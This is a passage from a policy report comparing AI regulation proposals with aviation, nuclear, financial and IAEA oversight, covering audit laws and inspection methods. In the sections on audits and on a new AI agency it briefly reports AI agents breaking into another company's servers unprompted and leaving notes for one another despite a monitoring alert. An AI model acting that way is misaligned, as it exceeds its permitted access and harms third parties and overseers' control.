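The FAA approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, then each aircraft that comes out of it. When one crashes, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates. Congress set up the board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, since an investigation may find that the regulator was at fault. The board cannot write rules or impose fines. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, and the government must reply to them within 90 days. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can investigate the cause of an accident without deciding who is liable.

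After a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning, and it criticised how airlines trained pilots and managed fatigue. Congress and the FAA then tightened the rules on pilots' experience, training and rest. No American airliner crashed with a large loss of life for nearly sixteen years, until a collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Better cockpit technology and the airlines' own safety programmes also contributed to that record.

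The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is aviation's best-known recent regulatory failure. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

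The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing gave the MCAS software about four times as much control over the tail as it had first told the FAA, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A December 2020 law limits what the FAA may delegate on critical features and penalises managers who pressure the employees doing the delegated work.

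The FAA had to delegate some certification work to Boeing, which had more engineers who knew the aircraft better. AI regulators face a more severe version of this problem. The 737 MAX case suggests that an AI regulator that relies on a company's own tests should at least require a new assessment when the product changes. Earlier test results may no longer apply if the developer then connects the model to the internet or removes a restriction.

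An accident board like the NTSB would be easier to copy for AI than FAA certification. AI agents leave detailed records, which an investigator could read much as the NTSB reads a flight recorder. But a break-in, unlike a plane crash, can be concealed, so the board would need a law requiring companies to report incidents. Certification is harder to copy because it depends on agreed engineering standards, and AI has few. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, argues in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that nobody thinks seat belts, inspections and pilot training make air travel overregulated. He is probably right about public opinion, but aircraft inspectors have agreed standards for judging whether a wing is sound. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three specialists including the National Security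 Agency's former chief AI officer and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, says that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models.

### Nuclear power: one agency with two jobs

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for making sure the stations were safe. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work, and that managers had played down their doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

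The split did not change the regulators' habits at once. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential inquiry found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and given too little attention to the safety of those already running. Supervision improved afterwards. No member of the public has been shown to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor.

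Critics say that the NRC achieved this partly by making reactors almost impossible to build. It issued no construction permits between 1978 and 2012. The first reactors to go from application to operation under the NRC were two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. An agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for power stations that never get built, so delay is the safer choice for its officials.

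The NRC is probably only part of the explanation. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Vogtle's worst delays came after the NRC had licensed it, when construction began with unfinished plans and the main contractor went bankrupt. Congress still decided in 2024 that the agency was too cautious and told it to adopt a mission that would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

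Both halves of this history bear on where to put an AI regulator. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. That department inherited the promotional side of the old Atomic Energy Commission and runs a national programme to speed up science with AI. Its weapons laboratories are very good at secret testing, which is a sound reason to use them, but the officials who judge whether a model is dangerous should not report to those whose success depends on using it. The Commerce Department, which several other bills prefer, has a similar conflict because it exists to promote American business. A separate office with its own head would reduce the conflict, though the same secretary would still oversee both that office and the department's promotional work.

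### Finance: who audits the auditors?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), founded in 1934, requires a company to publish its accounts and main risks, and leaves investors to judge whether its shares are a good investment. The company pays a private auditor to check the accounts.

Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, showed how private auditing can fail. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. The big accounting firms then reviewed one another, and Andersen had passed its latest review. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register auditors, set their standards, inspect their work and punish them. The Act also barred auditors from selling most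 consulting services to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts.

In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the figure overstates the problem. Even so, auditing can still be poor after twenty years of inspection, in a profession whose standards are far older than any in AI. The board's main achievement is that someone other than a rival firm now inspects auditors' work.

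FINRA, the industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis took as his model for AI, oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. It examines more than 3,000 firms and can expel them, but it missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff had once been a governor of FINRA's predecessor. Its examiners looked at his brokerage, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business over which they had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and ignored repeated warnings, so public supervision can fail too.

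In July 2026 the Trump administration considered a body similar to FINRA for AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped design and which would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that such a body could work, but that it would be risky to let AI companies fund their own evaluators. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008, and the ratings were far too generous. The article proposes that industry pay for shared testing equipment and that neutral funders pay for the work of deciding what "safe" means. It also notes that FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would produce many and would attract foreign spies.

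Securities law already requires companies to disclose some information about AI. Anthropic registered to sell shares in November, and almost a third of its filing concerned risks that its models could pose, CBS News reports. But the SEC requires these disclosures to protect Anthropic's investors, and a company can warn investors about a danger without doing anything to reduce it.

### The audits that AI law now contains

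Auditing has entered AI law faster than approval or licensing. The table shows the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who checks | Is the check compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor, every year | Yes, for the largest developers, from 2028 | Law since July |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors and state-approved organisations | No, but auditors must register | Law since September |
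| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator working with the company | No | Six companies signed in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Yes, before release | No Senate vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Yes | Sponsor is rewriting it |

Illinois has the strictest law in force, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo third-party safety audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Didech supports the audits because companies otherwise write their own safety plans and then decide whether the plans are good enough. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told CBS News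 that nobody has done this type of audit before, and that people may treat it as a "security blanket". Her group has an interest in avoiding the audits, but the Enron case gives her concern some support.

Two California laws regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past year. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. A company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit in its defence, though the court need not accept it as proof of care. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, and perhaps also to look for a lenient auditor.

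The state agency can remove an auditor from the register after a violation, a power similar to the accounting board's. But accounting firms in good standing with the state's accountancy board automatically satisfy some of the independence rules, even though knowing how to audit accounts is little preparation for testing a model. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both laws because they add state rules while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines and asked for advice on placing auditors inside the laboratories.

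The White House Accord looks like a voluntary version of Sarbanes-Oxley, with internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees, but it has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will settle standards among themselves. It also has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

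All three schemes mainly audit a company's procedures, as a financial audit does. California defines its audits as assessments of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the accord's auditors assess whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring operated as intended and raised an alert, but staff decided to carry on. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring worked would have passed the company, so the audit also has to cover what staff must do after an alert.

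The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to drug regulation because the government would do the testing. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, however, the bill requires companies only to take part in testing before release, so one with a bad result could still release its system. In September the two senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate had not voted by early December, and the bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley has meanwhile proposed making companies liable when they design agents recklessly, and he opposes letting them help write the rules (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

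The FRONTIER Act combines several of the precedents. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

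### One AI agency, or stronger existing ones?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, proposes a single new body in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). Its five members would have the power to demand reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license models and whether fees from AI companies should fund it. He prefers several members because they deliberate more and bring more points of view. The inquiry into Three Mile Island, however, recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator, because it was unclear who was in charge.

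Sunstein would also like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks Congress probably can't make it so after recent Supreme Court rulings. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the NRC and a member of the accident board, so an AI agency modelled on either could not count on the independence that Congress intended those bodies to have.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, opposes any new agency. Mangu-Ward quotes his argument that America had no "Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau" during the digital revolution and needs no Department of AI now. She adds that nobody knows how AI will develop, and that the leading companies would benefit from rules written with their help. Her concern about regulatory capture is reasonable, given Boeing's influence over its own certification and the AI companies' support for several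 of the audit laws. Thierer's internet precedent is less convincing. Parikh draws the opposite lesson from the same period, when social media companies grew with little oversight and many of their users became addicted.

Opponents of a powerful agency also fear that politicians would misuse it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill for a Cabinet-level regulator that would decide which advanced systems may proceed. *Bern notice*, published by Blaze Media, an outlet hostile to Sanders, objects that this would politicise AI. The danger is real. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's limits on military use of its models. The judge suspended her order for a week so that the government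 could appeal. A licensing agency would give officials more power to punish a company they disliked, unless the company could quickly challenge the agency's decisions in court.

The usual alternative is to strengthen the agencies that already regulate each industry. Joe Buccino, a retired army colonel, argues in RealClearWorld that the Department of Transportation should oversee self-driving cars, the health department medical AI and the SEC trading algorithms. He thinks one AI law for everything makes as little sense as one agency for aircraft and medicines. He is probably right about these uses, because the FDA already knows how a missed tumour harms a patient and a general AI agency would have to learn it. In September the G20 countries endorsed a similar principle of reserving new regulation for problems that existing laws cannot address.

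Some of the gravest problems with AI don't fall within any one sector. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers without anyone telling them to, and no regulator of cars, medicines or securities would have had reason to look at the model behind them. The incident also seems to contradict Buccino's claim, made early that year, that AI "has no agency" and that its risks come from human misuse, poor testing and bad incentives. Parikh replies to opponents of new powers that "No agency holds pre-deployment review authority" over advanced AI. The FDA does review AI in medical devices, but Parikh's claim holds for general-purpose models, because the June executive order made early access voluntary.

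The two positions are compatible if the new authority is small. It could review the few frontier models before their riskiest tests and before release, and leave hiring software, medical devices and cars to the agencies that know those fields. Several proposals include parts of this approach. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the government's standards institute write the safety standards and independent auditors check models before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

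They differ over when the government may stop a model. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government do so only through a federal court, and only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Requiring a court's approval would help protect against another improvised ban like the one in June. But it is hard to see how anyone could have shown on 27 June that agents leaving notes for one another posed such a risk. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes looked alike, before anyone had proved the cause, though it acted later than most other countries' regulators. The government could reasonably need less evidence to pause one test for a few days than to ban a product.

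Any of this would need an act of Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump has said that existing powers are adequate. Committees may also resist. Trahan and her co-author had to divide an earlier AI package into 11 bills because up to eight House committees could claim jurisdiction over it. Lau and colleagues report that in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, as committee chairs did when Congress designed the Department of Homeland Security.

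## How does the IAEA work, and what made it possible?

No legislature can give inspectors power over sovereign states the way Congress can give a regulator power over American companies. The IAEA has its powers because governments agreed to them in a series of bargains, which began with a failed attempt in 1946 and took until 1970 to complete.

### The plan that failed

In early 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, how an international body might control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. One of the five was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory.

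The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, rejected a system that relied mainly on inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and the consultants doubted that inspectors could police such plants while governments ran them and had reasons to cheat. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant. Nations could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize one of the authority's plants, which everyone would notice.

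President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

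The dispute over the order of steps was serious. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed in exchange for a promise. Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted any version either, since his own programme was well under way. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

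### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would store it safely and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. No country would have had to give up its weapons, and countries without a nuclear programme could have started one with the agency's material.

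Eisenhower's motives were partly self-interested. He noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still come out ahead. American companies also hoped to sell reactors. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that spreading reactors would spread the means of making bomb material. He was right that reactors can produce such material, and the need to deal with his objection is one reason the agency acquired inspectors.

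A conference in New York unanimously adopted the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute gives the agency two jobs, which are to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. Congress later split the American Atomic Energy Commission because it had a similar pair of jobs. Combining them in the IAEA was part of the bargain, since many governments joined for the technology and would not have joined an agency that only inspected them.

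Under the Statute, safeguards applied only to material and equipment that came through the agency, or where governments asked for them. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly supplied their partners directly, so the international store of uranium never came about, and for several years the agency had few plants to inspect.

### What each side got from the NPT

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States feared that an ally with its own bomb could drag it into a war, and the Soviet Union feared a West German bomb above all. Both therefore wanted a treaty, but talks stalled over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, including West Germany. After the United States let the plan lapse, the two countries presented identical drafts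 in August 1967. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

The treaty divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including what it produces itself. In return, the treaty recognises its right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the members to share that technology. All members, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

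The NPT was far easier for the two superpowers to accept than the Baruch Plan because they gave up very little. They agreed not to help other countries get the bomb, but neither wanted to help them anyway, and they did not have to let inspectors count their warheads.

Industrial countries without the bomb bargained harder. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets and that their nuclear industries would bear burdens that American firms escaped. In 1967 President Johnson responded to the worry about unequal burdens by offering to put American civilian plants under safeguards. To protect commercial secrets, the standard inspection agreement approved by the Board in 1971 limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in plants the state had declared. This concession helped bring West Germany and Japan into the treaty, but it left a large gap that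 Iraq later used.

Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea says it has left. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason. American protection made a bomb less attractive to Japan and West Germany, and American pressure stopped secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

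### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under IAEA safeguards, a state first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant is laid out, then reports whenever material arrives, leaves or changes form. Inspectors check each plant against its drawings, partly to make sure it has no hidden pipes or exits.

Inspectors then compare the records with the material. Their method depends on the material's form, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. Most reactors are "item" facilities, where the material stays in identifiable units such as fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count the units, check their serial numbers and measure their radiation. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as gas, liquid or powder. Inspectors there weigh containers and send small samples to a laboratory.

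Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they put seals on containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the footage shows no movement, they can rely on the last measurement instead of repeating it. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

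When the figures don't match, the agency asks the state for an explanation and may measure again or ask for more access. Most discrepancies are clerical mistakes or measurement errors. If the state can't or won't explain a serious one, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors.

The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, 13 in practice, and the annual conference of all member states elects the other 22, with quotas for each region. Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board can withdraw the agency's own assistance but cannot otherwise punish the state. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that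 sanctions and military action are up to the Security Council. The five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons each have a veto there.

### How much material, and how soon?

To judge how large a loss matters, IAEA inspectors use a unit called a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Enrichment raises this share, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. The significant quantities include material that would be wasted in making the bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some critics argue that a skilled designer would need much less, so the official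 figures may be too high.

Detection also has to come early enough for other governments to respond. The agency therefore bases its detection goals on roughly how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
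| Plutonium inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's goal for detecting missing separated plutonium is slightly longer than the time a well-prepared state would need to build a bomb with it. Inspectors could therefore discover that plutonium was missing only after it was already in a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants worried about this problem in 1946, and it is why some specialists think no country should run its own enrichment or reprocessing plant.

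A small example shows how the accounting works. Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 290. It should have 130 kilograms left, but when the operator stops the plant and measures everything, there are only 127. The gap is the "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

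120 + 300 − 290 − 127 = 3 kg

If the measurement errors together have a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms, a shortfall of 3 kilograms is two standard deviations. An honest factory would report a shortfall at least that large about once in 44 years by chance, so it is suspicious enough to investigate but does not prove that material was diverted. Inspectors would look first for "hold-up", the material that stays in pipes, filters and other equipment after a factory shuts down. If cleaning the filters recovered 2 kilograms, the remaining shortfall of 1 kilogram would be well within the measurement error.

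Hold-up can be large. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside equipment at a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai. The operator later recovered most of it.

Missing plutonium is harder to detect by measurement at larger plants. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, and somebody could remove enough for a bomb without making the annual balance look odd. Monthly balances help, because each covers about 670 kilograms and has an error of about 7 kilograms, but that is still nearly enough for a bomb. At large plants the agency therefore depends heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs.

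### What Iraq hid

Even if inspectors account for all the material a state declares, they can miss material it never declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year throughout the 1980s without finding a problem. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search the whole country. Inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

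Iraq had also planned to divert declared material. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from fuel under safeguards, and hoped to finish a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. The Gulf War interrupted the work. The plan was plausible because inspectors visited every six months, and a prepared state can turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within weeks.

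The agency had a legal right to seek "special inspections" elsewhere, but had never used it against an unwilling state and had no good way to know where to look. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to places without declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

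The protocol still does not let inspectors search anywhere at any time they choose, and each state decides whether to accept it. More than 140 have done so. Even then, the agency needs years of evidence before it will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية* reports that for 2025 the agency reached this conclusion about 75 states. For another 63, it reached this conclusion only about declared material and was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared.

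### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, the government dismantled the weapons, and the country joined the treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. The IAEA then had to check whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium, including the uranium from the weapons. Inspectors used years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much it could have produced, interviewed staff and visited the places where the bombs had been built. They found no sign that anything was missing.

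South Africa is the IAEA's clearest success in checking a former weapons programme, and that success depended on a government that wanted to convince others it had disarmed. It offered inspectors access to any site at any time. De Klerk had given up the weapons because the war in Angola was ending and he wanted to bring the country out of isolation as apartheid ended, not because of the inspectors.

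North Korea had the opposite intention. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and its waste and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

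The IAEA's technical work was excellent, but it did not stop North Korea's programme. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026) reports that North Korea's arsenal is now growing without any IAEA oversight.

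### Iran, from 2003 to the strikes of 2025

As Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors who went there in 2003 found that the government had concealed nuclear activities for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment for a time, but Iran resumed it, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

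The pressure contributed to the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted unusually close inspection, and other countries lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although the inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, from which it takes little further work to reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

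Inspectors using the newer methods found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, according to a June 2025 statement by the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi. They had reached the locations through complementary access in 2019 and 2020. Iran never explained the particles to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found it in breach of its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined.

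The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The definition of a significant quantity gives about the same number, since 60 per cent of 440.9 kilograms is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each.

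The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Before 13 June the inspectors had an estimate of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but after the strikes they did not know how much had survived or where all of it was. The strikes also prevented them from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June and they were due to inspect the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

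### The inspectors' exclusion since the strikes

Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. Iran later admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not check Iran's stocks, the less assurance it could give about them. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and their forces hit nuclear sites again. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum meant to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspectors were still waiting at the end of November.

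The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board had put off the decision three times in the fifteen months since its finding, although the Statute says it "shall" report a breach. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new measure in the Council. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". The procedure was the same as in 2006, but Russia and China no longer supported putting pressure on Iran.

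Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October Grossi told the Security Council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation". In November his agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This reflects missing information and does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

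Iran says that damage and continuing danger make visits impossible, and that it will accept verification only as part of a wider agreement. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran has some grounds for complaint, because two nuclear-armed states bombed plants that were under international inspection, but this gives it no right to keep its stock secret. The four Western powers on the Board also say that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

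Other governments may conclude from these two cases that building a bomb is safer than admitting inspectors. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built bombs without being attacked, while Iran was attacked even though it had stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to its declared plants. The comparison leaves out Iran's long record of concealment and North Korea's ability to threaten Seoul with artillery before it had any bomb. Even so, it weakens the promise that openness brings safety. Grossi told the UN General Assembly in October that he was hearing worrying reports of other countries discussing nuclear weapons.

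### Limited powers and a small budget

The agency needs a government's cooperation even to establish what happened in the past. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials said was a secret reactor. Inspectors visited once, found uranium particles and then got little further help. The files stayed closed until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government opened them. In September 2026, eighteen years after the inquiry began, Grossi reported that Assad's government had been building a reactor suited to making weapons material.

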